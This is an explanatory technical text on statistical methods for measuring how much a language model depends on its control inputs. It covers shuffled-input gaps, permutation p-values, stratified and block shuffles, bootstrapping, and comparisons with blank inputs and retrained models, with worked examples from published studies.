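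The individual gaps need not add up to the joint gap. Suppose each review in the one-word corpus has a sentiment label and a star rating that always agree. One perfect model might weight the two equally, giving the matching word a probability of 0.8 when they agree and each word 0.5 when they conflict. Shuffling either the label or the rating alone raises the loss by 0.096 nats. Shuffling both together raises it by 0.416 nats, more than twice the sum of the individual gaps. A second model that uses only the label would predict just as well, but its gap would be 0.416 nats for the label and zero for the rating. A small gap for one attribute may therefore mean that another attribute carries the same information.

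A tester can also restrict donors to the same stratum, such as the same product category, so that a camera review receives its label from another camera review. This measures what the label adds when the kind of product stays the same, whereas a free shuffle also counts what the label reveals about the kind of product. Shuffling within strata also avoids combinations that couldn't occur. For user histories, a tester can take a related approach and choose donors with similar interests.

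Shuffling within strata also changes how many labels stay the same. Suppose half the reviews are of restaurants, 90% of them positive, and half are of repair shops, 10% of them positive. Labels are evenly split overall, so a free shuffle leaves half of them unchanged, while a shuffle within each kind of business leaves 82% unchanged. If a wrong label raises the loss by 0.832 nats in both groups, the gap falls from 0.416 to 0.150 nats only because fewer labels change, and the fall should not be attributed to the model's use of the business type. Comparing the average rise in loss among reviews whose labels changed avoids this mistake.

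### How many shuffles to draw

Repeating the shuffle and averaging the results reduces the effect of which text happened to receive which donor's control input. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how much the particular shuffle can matter. The study shuffles context words rather than control inputs, but it also compares a language model's perplexity on the same target before and after a shuffle. It measures how much having the preceding words in their proper order helps the model predict a 30-token passage, then fits a curve to show how this benefit declines with distance. The main analysis used one random shuffle for each target and context length.

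To check whether one shuffle was enough, Barenholtz drew 20 shuffles for each of up to about 25 documents in each of nine collections. In the German collection of TED talks, the fit of the curve, measured by $r^2$ (1 is a perfect fit), improved from 0.66 with one shuffle to 0.97 with the average of 20. In Finnish literary prose it rose from 0.55 to 0.97. The average rate of decline across collections was the same either way, with an exponent of 1.04, so the main finding did not depend on the extra shuffles. But with one shuffle, the exponent for a single collection could differ from its 20-shuffle average by as much as 0.28, and some of the apparent variation between languages was noise from the shuffling.

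In a permutation ablation, then, one shuffle may be adequate for an average over a large test set but poor for anything finer, such as the gap for one topic or one user. More shuffles can't make up for a shortage of texts. If, in the earlier example with 400 texts, half of the variance in the differences comes from the choice of donor and half from the texts themselves, one shuffle gives a standard error of about 0.0071 nats, 20 give 0.0051, and no number can bring it below 0.0050. Twenty shuffles are therefore plenty for estimating the size of this gap, though a significance test may need many more.

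### What the p-value tests

The gap measures how much the loss rises. A significance test checks whether the matched pairing does better than random pairings, but it gives little information about how much better. Fisher and colleagues likewise point out that a hypothesis test may detect a relationship without describing its strength.

For the test, the tester draws $m$ plain random shuffles and computes the average loss for each. Let $b$ be the number of shuffles whose loss is as low as the matched loss or lower. Then

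$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

The null hypothesis is that the control inputs are exchangeable across the texts, meaning that every assignment of these inputs to these texts was equally likely. Under this hypothesis, the matched loss is equally likely to have any rank among the $m + 1$ losses, so the chance that it is the lowest is $1/(m+1)$. This is also the smallest possible p-value.

Many programs compute $b/m$ instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this rejects a true null hypothesis too often. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a test using $b/m$ rejects the null hypothesis when $b$ is 0 or 1. If the null hypothesis is true, that happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) counts the original arrangement as one of the shuffles, so the corrected formula, $(b+1)/(m+1)$,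 is the share of arrangements that do at least as well as the original.

The error matters most when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. Castillo and colleagues' 844 control features would raise a milder form of the problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below about 0.00006, which would take at least 16,879 shuffles. *The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) describes another way to test many inputs. The method computes a valid p-value for each input from the held-out error of any predictive model and lets the tester limit the share of false discoveries.

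If a model ignores its control input, every shuffle ties with the matched loss, so $b$ equals $m$ and $p$ is 1. But a high p-value does not show that the model ignores its input, because the null hypothesis is also true in the earlier case of a model that depends on random numbers unrelated to the texts.

A low p-value doesn't show that the input adds information beyond the prefix either, because a free shuffle breaks the input's link to the prefix as well as its link to the target. In the earlier table, the label on a 100-word review contributed almost nothing, yet its gap would be highly significant with a reasonable number of reviews. To test what the label adds beyond the prefix, the tester would have to draw replacement labels from those that are plausible given the prefix.

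### An example with 19 and 999 shuffles

As an invented example, suppose two models each score the same 500 reviews. For model A, the matched loss is 3.210 nats per token and the shuffled losses average 3.254. For model B, the figures are 3.250 and 3.256. For both models, the shuffled losses have a standard deviation of 0.004 across shuffles.

| Model | Gap (nats) | Shuffles | Shuffles as good as matched | p |
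|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.044 | 19 | 0 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.044 | 999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.006 | 19 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.006 | 999 | 67 | 0.068 |

Model A's p-value falls by a factor of fifty between the first two rows, although the model is the same. Each p-value is the lowest possible for its number of shuffles. Model A's matched loss is eleven standard deviations below the average shuffled loss, so more shuffles would keep lowering the p-value.

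With only 19 shuffles, model B's p-value depends heavily on which shuffles are drawn. There is about a 27% chance that none of the 19 matches the true pairing, which would give a p-value of 0.05 instead of 0.10. Phipson and Smyth note that the corrected formula remains valid with few shuffles, and that using few only reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. This holds only if the tester chooses the number of shuffles in advance and doesn't try new random seeds until the result looks better.

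With 50,000 reviews instead of 500, the standard deviation between shuffles would shrink to about 0.0004 nats. Model B's gap of 0.006 nats would then equal 15 standard deviations, and 999 shuffles would almost certainly give a p-value of 0.001, the same as model A's. But shuffling would still raise model B's perplexity by only 0.6%, compared with 4.5% for model A.

Obtaining a very small p-value this way takes many shuffles. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model saw a benchmark during training by comparing the probability the model gives to the benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives to shuffled orders. For one benchmark, a permutation test would have needed about $10^{11}$ shuffles to match the p-value the paper obtained by another method. That method divides the benchmark into 50 parts,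 subtracts the average shuffled log-probability from the original one in each part, and uses a t-test to check whether the mean difference is zero.

One can test a permutation gap the same way, by averaging each user's differences over, say, 20 shuffles and applying a t-test across users. The p-value then has no floor at $1/(m+1)$, but it is approximate, because the test relies on having many users and because users who serve as one another's donors aren't fully independent.

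### Restricted shuffles and related texts

Derangements work well for measuring the gap, but using them to compute the p-value is questionable. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) notes that the literature usually requires the permitted shuffles to form a group. Roughly, this means that the set includes the original order and that applying two permitted shuffles in a row gives another permitted shuffle. Derangements exclude the original order, so they don't form a group.

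Suppose, as an extreme case, that a tester with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews permits only shuffles that change every label. Only one relabelling does this, so 19 shuffles produce the same loss 19 times. If the labels are unrelated to the texts, the true labels give a lower loss than the flipped ones half the time. In those cases the formula gives a p-value of 0.05, so the test would have a false alarm rate of 50%.

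*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) develops a p-value for sets of shuffles that aren't groups, and *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* gives the version for any fixed set. The tester draws one extra shuffle from the set and undoes it before applying each of the others. In the extreme case, this flips every label twice and restores the original labels, so every comparison is a tie and the p-value is 1, which makes the test valid but useless. With hundreds of texts, a derangement differs from a plain shuffle by about one text, so the distortion should be slight. But plain shuffles are just as easy to draw and need no correction, so it makes sense to use them for the p-value and derangements for the gap.

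Texts by the same author are a more serious problem. Suppose 40 users have written 25 reviews each, and the control input is the user's age group. Shuffling the 1,000 reviews one by one treats them as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about age, when there are only 40 people. If one age group includes several users with an unusual style, the matched labels can look far better than the shuffled ones by chance. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) deals with this problem in data with repeated measurements or related subjects by using only rearrangements that preserve the dependence between observations. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* likewise treats each subject's observations as a block. For age groups, this means shuffling the labels between users and giving all of a user's reviews the same label. Sentiment varies among a user's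 reviews, so the tester can shuffle sentiment labels within each user's reviews.

Shuffling whole users leaves fewer possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth consider dividing ten items into two groups of five, which can be done in only 252 ways, so the p-value can't go below about 0.004 however many shuffles the tester draws. In such small samples, random shuffles often repeat one another or the original, and the formula gives a p-value that is somewhat too high. When none of 100 shuffles matches the observed result, the formula gives 0.0099, but the exact value is 0.0080.

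### Variation between users, documents and training runs

The spread of the losses across shuffles shows the range that random pairing would produce. To estimate how much the gap might change with a different set of texts, which this spread doesn't measure, the tester can use a bootstrap. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the test set with replacement, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

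The bootstrap should resample whole users or documents. Suppose 100 users have 20 texts each, and 30% of the variance in the differences lies between users. The 2,000 texts then carry only as much information as about 300 independent texts, and a bootstrap that draws texts individually would give an interval about 2.6 times too narrow. For this reason, Barenholtz resamples documents, drawing 2,000 bootstrap samples. Romanova and colleagues resample users and weight each by the number of test items. They find that with about five items per user, an individual user's gap is mostly noise.

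Everything above applies to one trained model, and retraining would produce a different one. Romanova and colleagues trained one configuration twice with the same random seed, and accuracy still fell from 74.5% to 73.5% because the low-precision arithmetic was not fully repeatable. Across three models with different seeds, replacing users' histories with those of random users lowered accuracy by 10.7, 8.9 and 10.8 percentage points. The mean drop is 10.1 points, with a t-interval of about 7.4 to 12.8.

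A bootstrap over three seeds is less reliable than it looks because it can draw only ten different combinations. Romanova and colleagues therefore report t-intervals as well. In their comparison with closely matched donors, the user's own history had an advantage of 0.9 points. The bootstrap interval (0.1 to 1.8) excludes zero, but the t-interval (−0.3 to 2.1) includes it. A paper that reports one trained model can support a claim about that model, but a claim about the architecture or the training method needs several trained models.

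### A stratified test of simulated users

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a label-permutation test to check whether simulated personas behave consistently. A language model plays a persona, such as a film character, and fills in a personality questionnaire. It then chooses what to do in a series of everyday situations and writes answers to open-ended questions. Each exercise yields a profile of six traits. If the model is following the persona, its behaviour should match that persona's questionnaire better than any other persona's.

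Zhang and colleagues test 75 well-known personas on four models, describing them to each model in five ways, which makes 20 combinations of model and description. In each combination, they count how often a persona's behaviour is closest to its own questionnaire. They shuffle the persona labels 10,000 times within each combination and add up the correct matches across all 20. Shuffling within combinations avoids comparing one model's style of answering with another's.

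Chance alone would give about 20 correct matches out of 1,500, one for each combination, just as a plain shuffle leaves one item in place on average. The situational choices gave about 231 correct matches (15%) and the open-ended answers about 154 (10%). Both are at least 30 standard deviations above chance, and Zhang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001. The evidence that behaviour reflects the persona is overwhelming, but the effect is usually too weak to identify which persona it is.

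One weakness of the test is that it shuffles each of the 20 combinations separately, although the same 75 personas appear in all of them. Zhang and colleagues say that this accounts for the shared personas, but it would do so only if a chance match in one combination didn't make a match in another more likely. That is doubtful when the personas and questions are the same. Using the same shuffle of persona labels in all 20 combinations would preserve the dependence between them.

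The conclusion very probably still holds. If the 20 combinations were exact copies of one another, the standard deviation under chance would be roughly 20 matches instead of 4 or 5. Even then, 154 matches would be almost seven standard deviations above the expected 20.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each of the 20 combinations separately. All 20 were significant for the situational choices, and 16 were significant for the open-ended answers. They do not average the 20 p-values, because the mean of several p-values is neither a valid significance level nor a measure of effect size. The same applies to a permutation ablation repeated over several models or data sets. The tester can instead report how many of the individual tests were significant and combine the losses in a single overall test.

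## Comparing with a blank input and with a model trained without it

A model can have a large permutation gap and still predict worse than it would without its control input, like the overconfident model of the one-word corpus, which gave the agreeing word a probability of 0.99. The gap can't reveal this, because it compares two losses from a model that has a label both times. The loss of a model trained without the input divides the gap into a harm and a benefit:

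$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{without}})}_{\text{harm from a wrong input}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{matched}})}_{\text{benefit of the right input}}$$

For the perfect model of the corpus, the harm is 0.223 nats and the benefit is 0.193 nats, as found earlier. For the overconfident model, the harm is 1.614 nats and the benefit is −0.236 nats.

### Four contrasts

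The tester can also give the original model a blank input. This adds a fourth loss to those from the matched inputs, the shuffled inputs, and the model trained without the input. Four contrasts between these losses are useful.

| Contrast | Needs a second model? | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled minus matched | No | Does the model depend on getting this text's input and not another's? |
| Blank minus matched | No | How much worse does this model predict when its input is taken away? |
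| Without minus matched | Yes | Does a model with the input predict better than one that never had it? |
| Shuffled minus without | Yes | Is a wrong input worse than none at all? |

Only "without minus matched" supports the claim that the input improves prediction. "Shuffled minus without" is usually positive. If it is negative, then even with the wrong inputs the model predicts better than the one trained without the input, so some of its advantage must come from something other than the correct pairing, such as extra parameters.

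Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, consider similar tests for models that read two texts, such as a premise and a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. They object that a model trained on the hypothesis alone is a different model, so testing it shows what the data contain, not what the full model does. They also reject removing the premise from the full model's input, because an unchanged prediction could mean either that the model ignores premises or that it behaves oddly without one. They prefer to swap in the premise of a random other example and count how often the prediction changes. This is the right choice for their question, which is whether predictions depend on the premise, but it can't show how much the premise improves them.

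The benefit can't replace a test of dependence either. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, a 2022 paper on the same task, reports tests on premises edited so that the correct answer changes. Full models can change their answers to match, even on examples where the hypothesis alone had been enough to answer correctly.

### When a blank input is fair

A blank is a fair substitute for having no input if the model's predictions from the blank match those of a model trained without the input. Suppose the perfect model of the one-word corpus receives its label as a vector, and the tester replaces the vector with zeros, which never occurred in training. If the model happens to treat zeros like "positive", it gives "good" a probability of 0.8 for every review, and its loss is 0.916 nats. Blanking then raises the loss by 0.416 nats, more than twice the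 label's true contribution. If the model instead gives each word a probability of one half, blanking raises the loss by 0.193 nats, which is the label's true contribution.

If a model predicts perfectly with matched inputs, comparing it with an unfamiliar blank can overstate the benefit of the inputs but not understate it. The blank is the same for every text, so the model can use only the prefix to predict, and its expected loss can't fall below the uncertainty that remains given the prefix. With an imperfect model, the comparison can err in either direction. In practice it seems more likely to overstate the benefit, as it did in Romanova and colleagues' news task, where hiding the histories made their benefit look about twice as large as it was.

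*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) raises the same concern about zeros, averages and resampled values, because the result may reflect how the model behaves on nonsensical inputs. It distinguishes deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which replaces it with misleading information. Shuffling the control inputs does both. A blank input should only delete information, but if the model treats zeros as "positive", it gets the wrong sentiment for every negative review.

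The simplest remedy is to include blank inputs in training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on web documents, each preceded by its web domain, then tested them on ten tasks without the domain.

| Training data | Average score without the domain |
|---|---|
| No domains | 55.7 |
| Domains on every document | 50.3 |
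| Domains on 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Domains for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |

The model trained with domains on every document scored poorly without them mostly because it had never been trained without them, so its score alone does not prove that domains are valuable. Gao and colleagues ran each version only once because of the cost, so the difference between 56.4 and 56.7 means little, but the fall to 50.3 is large.

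A model given a blank input can have the same average loss as a model trained without that input, yet do much worse at some positions. Higuchi and colleagues masked the labels in half of their training sequences. With masked labels, the resulting models had about the same next-token loss as a model trained without labels, and with real labels their loss was much lower. But given only five tokens and no label, the model trained without labels went on to produce a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, while the model trained with all five labels never did. With 50 tokens, the figures were 83% and 82%. Most tokens in a long text have a long prefix, so a problem at the start, where a control input usually matters most, can have little effect on the average loss. Comparing the losses by position can help detect such a problem.

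*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also found that training text classifiers on incomplete inputs made such inputs much less unfamiliar to them, whichever removal method it used. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that a model trained with random masks learns, approximately, to average its predictions over the values the missing input might have had. The masks must be independent of the data, or the model can learn from the mask itself. Ficler and Goldberg, for instance, gave reviews without a score the sentiment value "none". Their model saw "none" only with unscored reviews, which may differ from the others in more than their missing score, so "none" may not work as a neutral blank.

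When the control input has few values, the tester can do the averaging directly and avoid blanks altogether. For a text $x$ with no prefix, the probability without a label is

$$q(x) = \sum_c p(c)\, q(x \mid c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of texts with label $c$. In the one-word corpus this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5, so the loss is 0.693 nats, exactly that of the separate model. The scores saved for the shuffles are enough to compute it. The tester has to average the probabilities of the whole text and then take the logarithm, because averaging the two losses would give 0.916, the shuffled loss. If there is a prefix, $p(c)$ should be the probability of the label given that prefix. For an imperfect model the result is an estimate, since a model trained without the label might do better or worse, but it costs almost nothing.

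### Where the retrained comparison comes from

In language research, the usual reference for training a model without one of its inputs is Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*. They weren't the first to try it, and they cite similar work on questions about images and on premises and hypotheses. Their contribution was to test several well-known reading benchmarks this way. Each benchmark asks questions about a passage. To remove the information in the questions, they assigned questions to passages at random, and to remove the information in the passages they randomized those instead. The architecture stayed the same. (Training on wrongly assigned inputs makes this a close relative of the shuffle-trained control.)

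On a test that asks for a missing verb in a children's story, one model scored 52.5% with the question and the 20-sentence passage, and 55.7% with only the question. On CNN news articles, another model fell from 77.8% with both to 25.6% with only the question and 38.3% with only the passage. Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone who reports an improvement on such a task also report results without the question and without the passage. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a new method is better at combining the two or just better at classifying passages.

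A model can benefit greatly from an input without using it the way its designers intended. In one example from *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a model that sees only the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" gets the answer wrong. Adding a single word from the premise, "camera", corrects it, because children near cameras are smiling in the training data. A user's history might lower a language model's loss in an equally shallow way, for example by revealing one phrase that the user repeats.

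Lei, G'Sell and colleagues describe a general version of this comparison, called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). They fit a model on half the data, refit it without one variable, and measure how much the error rises on each example in the other half. A sign test or a Wilcoxon test then checks whether the median rise is above zero. In their example with 500 variables, of which five mattered, the lasso (a form of linear regression that discards weak variables) kept 17. The median rise was clearly above zero for the five real variables and close to zero for the other twelve. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines LOCO for any loss. With negative log-probability as the loss, LOCO is "without minus matched". The sign and Wilcoxon tests apply only to the two fitted models, so they don't account for variation between training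 runs.

Hooker and Mentch show how far LOCO and shuffling can diverge when inputs are related. In a linear regression with squared error, let $\hat\beta$ be the coefficient of input $x$, and let $\delta$ be the part of $x$ that the other inputs can't predict. Then

$$\text{shuffling} = 2\hat\beta^2 \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \qquad \text{dropping and refitting} \approx \hat\beta^2 \sum_i \delta_i^2$$

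If $x$ has a correlation of 0.9 with one other input and none with the rest, $\delta$ has only 19% of the variance of $x$. Shuffling $x$ then gives a figure about 10.5 times as large as dropping it. In their data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it in a fixed model but quite unimportant when they retrained the model on shuffled temperatures. Other variables in such data can partly predict temperature, and a label that can largely be inferred from the prefix is in the same position.

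### Ficler and Goldberg's film reviews

Ficler and Goldberg made both the fixed-model comparison and the retrained one in 2017. They collected about a million reviews of 7,500 films from the Rotten Tomatoes website and split them into 2.77 million sentences, of which 2,158 formed the test set. Each sentence had six attributes:

- Sentiment came from the reviewer's score (positive, neutral, negative or none).
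- Professional style meant that a critic or one of the site's "super-reviewers" wrote the review.
- Personal voice meant that the sentence contained "I" or "my".
- A sentence was descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives.
- Length had four ranges, from up to ten words to more than 40.
- Theme was plot, acting, production, effects or other, according to lists of words.

The model that received all six attributes had a test perplexity of 23.3, compared with 24.4 for a model trained without them. The benefit is $\ln(24.4/23.3)$, or 0.046 nats per token, which is small for six attributes, four of which come from the words of the sentence.

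Ficler and Goldberg next compared the conditional model with dedicated models, each trained only on sentences with certain attribute values, such as impersonal and positive. They added one condition at a time, in four different sequences. In some sequences the dedicated model did better for the first two or three conditions, while it still had plenty of training sentences, but fell behind as further conditions reduced its training data. Its better results with few conditions suggest that the conditional model wasn't making full use of its attributes. Still, the conditional model is clearly the better choice for someone who needs six attributes at once.

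Finally, they gave the conditional model the wrong value of one attribute and left the other five correct. They did this only for the four attributes that have opposite values, so there are no figures for length or theme.

| Attribute with the wrong value | Perplexity | Rise over correct values (nats) | Difference from the model without attributes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal voice | 27.5 | 0.166 | +0.120 |
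| Descriptive | 27.2 | 0.155 | +0.109 |
| Professional | 25.0 | 0.070 | +0.024 |
| Sentiment | 24.3 | 0.042 | −0.004 |

Ficler and Goldberg conclude that the model distinguishes personal voice and descriptive text better than it distinguishes sentiment and professional style. That is a fair reading, but the definitions probably explain much of the difference. A sentence is personal exactly when it contains "I" or "my", so a model conditioned on an impersonal voice should give "I" almost no probability, and a single "I" then adds a lot to the loss. A film's score applies to the whole review and may not suit every sentence in it, so it is a weaker guide to the words in any one sentence. Neutral and unscored sentences also have no opposite sentiment, and if they stayed in the test set unchanged, they lowered the average increase in loss for sentiment.

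A model given the wrong sentiment does about as badly as one trained with no attributes, even though its other five attributes are correct. One wrong attribute can therefore cancel the benefit of having all six, but this doesn't show how much a correct sentiment adds. To measure that, Ficler and Goldberg would have needed a model trained with the other five attributes and without sentiment. The same applies to any paper that shuffles one attribute but trains its comparison model without any.

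### Extra capacity and other differences between the models

A model with a control input often has more parameters than one without. The difference is probably harmless in Ficler and Goldberg's case. Their network takes 256 numbers for each word and 20 for each of six attributes. If the model without attributes lacked only those 120 attribute numbers, it had about half a million fewer weights, roughly 1% of the total.

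It mattered more for Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*. For each of the 100 most active users in a collection of Reddit posts, they learned a separate vector for every word, so "health" could be close to "insurance" for one person and to "mental" for another. Their language model received both the user's vector and a general vector for each word. They compared it with a model that had only general vectors and with one that had a single vector per user.

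| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| General word vectors | 65.53 |
| General vectors twice as large | 64.21 |
| General vectors and one vector per user | 66.70 |
| General vectors and personal word vectors | 62.43 |

Personal word vectors lower the loss by 0.048 nats compared with the ordinary baseline. But doubling the size of the general vectors lowers it by 0.020 nats without adding any information about the user, so at most the remaining 0.028 nats, or 58% of the improvement, can be due to personalization. Welch and colleagues report that the personal vectors still did significantly better than the enlarged baseline.

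Doubling the general vectors gives the enlarged baseline an input as wide as the personalized model's, but the baseline still has far fewer vector values. It has about 35 million, while the personalized model has about 1.8 billion, from 101 sets of vectors for 177,000 words. Welch and colleagues also trained their vectors on all the available posts. If these included the posts they later used for testing, the personal vectors may have had an unfair advantage.

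The single user vector, the more common method, did worse than using no user information. A permutation test could easily have missed this, because swapping vectors that the model had learned to rely on would still have raised its loss.

The mere presence of another input can also change how a model trains. In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied translation models that read the previous sentence through an extra encoder. From Chinese to English, the model without context scored 18.0 BLEU, the one trained with the true previous sentence scored 19.4, and the one trained with random words in its place scored 19.5. With stronger dropout, the three scored 19.7, 20.0 and 20.3, respectively. From English to German, one model scored 31.0 with its context encoder switched off after training, while the model trained without context scored 30.2. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude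 that the extra encoder acts mainly as a source of noise that reduces overfitting. When the data set is small, a comparison model therefore needs its own tuning, especially of dropout.

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, avoid such differences by using one model for both sides of the comparison. They vary the number of context sentences at random during training so that the model can translate with or without them, then subtract the loss with context from the loss without it. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) adopts the method because any difference must then come from the context. This is still a comparison with a blank input, but the training data included blank inputs too. The method rules out differences in architecture, training and random seed, but a model that learns both tasks may do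 each slightly less well than a model trained for only one.

### When retraining is worth the cost

A permutation test requires only extra scoring, whereas comparing with a model trained without the input requires another training run, and often several. Suppose the loss varies between repeated runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats. The difference between one run of each model then has a standard deviation of 0.007 nats, which falls to 0.004 if three runs of each are averaged. A benefit of 0.046 nats would be clear from one run of each model, but a benefit of 0.01 nats would be doubtful even with three.

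Retraining takes more compute as the number of attributes grows. Measuring what each of Ficler and Goldberg's six attributes adds to the other five would require training six more models, and testing every combination would take 64 in total. Retraining without each of Castillo and colleagues' 844 control features is impractical, though leaving out a few groups of features might be feasible. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also identifies the compute required as the main drawback of retraining.

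Researchers who have not yet trained the model can avoid most of this extra training by replacing the control input with a blank in, say, a tenth of the training examples, chosen at random. They can then measure the matched, shuffled and blank losses on the finished model, and train a smaller pair of models, with and without the input, to check whether the blank is a fair comparison. A full comparison is practical anyway if training adjusts only a small module added to a frozen large model, as in Romanova and colleagues' work.

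Showing that the input improves prediction requires a second model trained without it, or at least a blank input that was used in training. The second model is unnecessary if the claim is only that the finished model depends on its input.

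## What a small or zero gap can mean

A seemingly negligible permutation gap of 0.02 nats per token is about the size of some differences found in current research on personalization. *Less Is Personal* (2026) selects the parts of a user's history that a language model should read. The user's own profile raised the log-likelihood of the reference text by 0.041 per token, and the profile of another user with similar content raised it by 0.024. If the logarithms are natural, replacing the user's profile with the other one raises perplexity by only 1.7%.

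A gap this small, or of zero, can have several causes that require different responses. Donors that share the text's label also shrink the gap, so the tester should correct for them first. The tester can then distinguish most of the other causes by examining the model's outputs and the gaps on single tokens.

| Cause | Outputs under two inputs | Gaps on single tokens | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
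| The model ignores the input | Identical | All zero | Try very different inputs on the same text |
| The prefix reveals the input | Differ mostly near the start | Largest on the opening tokens | Shorten the prefix |
| Few tokens depend on the input | Differ at a few positions | Large on a few tokens | Look at those tokens |
| The reaction is unrelated to the text | Differ widely | Positive and negative, cancelling out | Compare the divergence with the gap |
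| Training stopped too early | Identical or nearly so | Zero or nearly so | Test later checkpoints |

### The model ignores the input

A model that ignores its control input has a gap of zero on every text. A tester can check for this by scoring a few texts under several very different inputs and comparing the probabilities token by token. If the probabilities all match to within rounding error, the input has no effect on those texts.

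A small or zero gap may come from a software fault. A length limit may cut off the control code, or the evaluation program may pass the same input in both runs. A branch whose weights start at zero, like the cross-attention in Romanova and colleagues' model, may have stayed at zero. Comparing the model's internal vectors under two inputs helps locate the problem. If the vectors are identical at the layer where the input should enter, the input did not reach that layer.

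Ewald and colleagues give two further reasons why a model might not use an informative input. The model may fit the data poorly, or learning the relationship may not lower its loss. In their example, an input affects only how widely the outcome scatters around its average. The model with the lowest squared error predicts the average, so it ignores the input and has a gap of zero. This problem affects language models less because their loss depends on the whole distribution. Even if a label only made an author's word choice more varied, using it would help lower the loss.

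A zero gap can also mean that there was nothing to learn from the control input. Ewald and colleagues prove this for a model with the lowest possible log-probability loss, provided that the input is independent of the other variables, both overall and among cases with the same outcome. Trained language models rarely reach that loss, and control inputs are usually related to the prefix, so the result seldom applies.

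### The prefix already reveals the input

When the prefix reveals the attribute, a model may hardly need the label. In the earlier corpus of longer reviews, each word agrees with the sentiment 80% of the time. If a tenth of the training labels are wrong, a model that fits this data as well as possible treats the label as strong evidence but not proof, so the words of the review can outweigh it. With correct labels at test time and random donors, the gap then shrinks quickly with each successive word.

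| Position of the word | Permutation gap (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.002 |

This model gives a long review about nine times as much probability with the right label as with the wrong one. Half of all random donors have the right label, so the total gap is half of $\ln 9$, or 1.10 nats. Over 100 words that is 0.011 nats per word, which a tester could mistake for zero, although the gap on the first word is nearly thirty times as large. The gap can still be large when the prefix reveals the label. The earlier model that never saw a wrong label kept a gap of 0.416 nats per word however long the review was.

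Other prediction models behave similarly. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) simulates an outcome that depends on one variable, and includes a second variable that is correlated with the first but gives no further information about the outcome. For a large set of standard models, the permutation importance of the second variable tended to zero. Support vector regression and nearest-neighbour models still depended on it slightly when the correlation was very high.

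The simplest check is to report the gap by position, or to score only the opening tokens. A tester can also score the same target after a shorter prefix. In the example, removing the first nine words raises the gap on the tenth from 0.019 to 0.314 nats, whereas a model that ignores its control input has a gap of zero at any prefix length. Cutting at the start of a sentence or paragraph is best, since texts that begin mid-sentence may be rare in the model's training data.

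A probe, which is a small classifier trained to recover the control input from a frozen model's internal vectors, can show how early in a text the input can be inferred. In Higuchi and colleagues' artificial language, five two-valued labels specify which of 32 grammars produced a text. After five tokens, probes on models trained with three or five of the labels did no better than chance, while probes on a model trained without labels did much better. By 50 or 100 tokens the difference had largely disappeared. In that language, a label matters most to these models in the first few dozen tokens. But a probe shows only that the information is present, so one still has to measure the gap with a short prefix to show that the model uses the label when it has nothing else to go on.

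### The effect sits in a few tokens or a few texts

Suppose shuffling lowers the log-probability of 3% of the tokens by 0.5 nats each and leaves the rest unchanged. The average gap is then 0.015 nats, and perplexity rises only from 20.0 to 20.3. But each affected token loses about 40% of its probability, and these tokens may be the words that make a review negative. The tester should therefore save the difference for every token before averaging.

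In an early study of this kind, *SAM* (Semantic Attribute Modulation), Hu, Hua and colleagues (2017) trained language models with and without document attributes such as a news article's category. Adding the category lowered perplexity from 117.1 to 113.5 on Wall Street Journal text and from 76.7 to 73.8 on BBC news, reductions of 0.031 and 0.039 nats per token. They then listed the words whose prediction changed most and least.

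| Change after adding the category | Examples from political articles |
|---|---|
| Better | ireland, bush, chairman, fiscal, to, be |
| About the same | both, many, but, been, the |
| Worse | gm, stock, orders, law |

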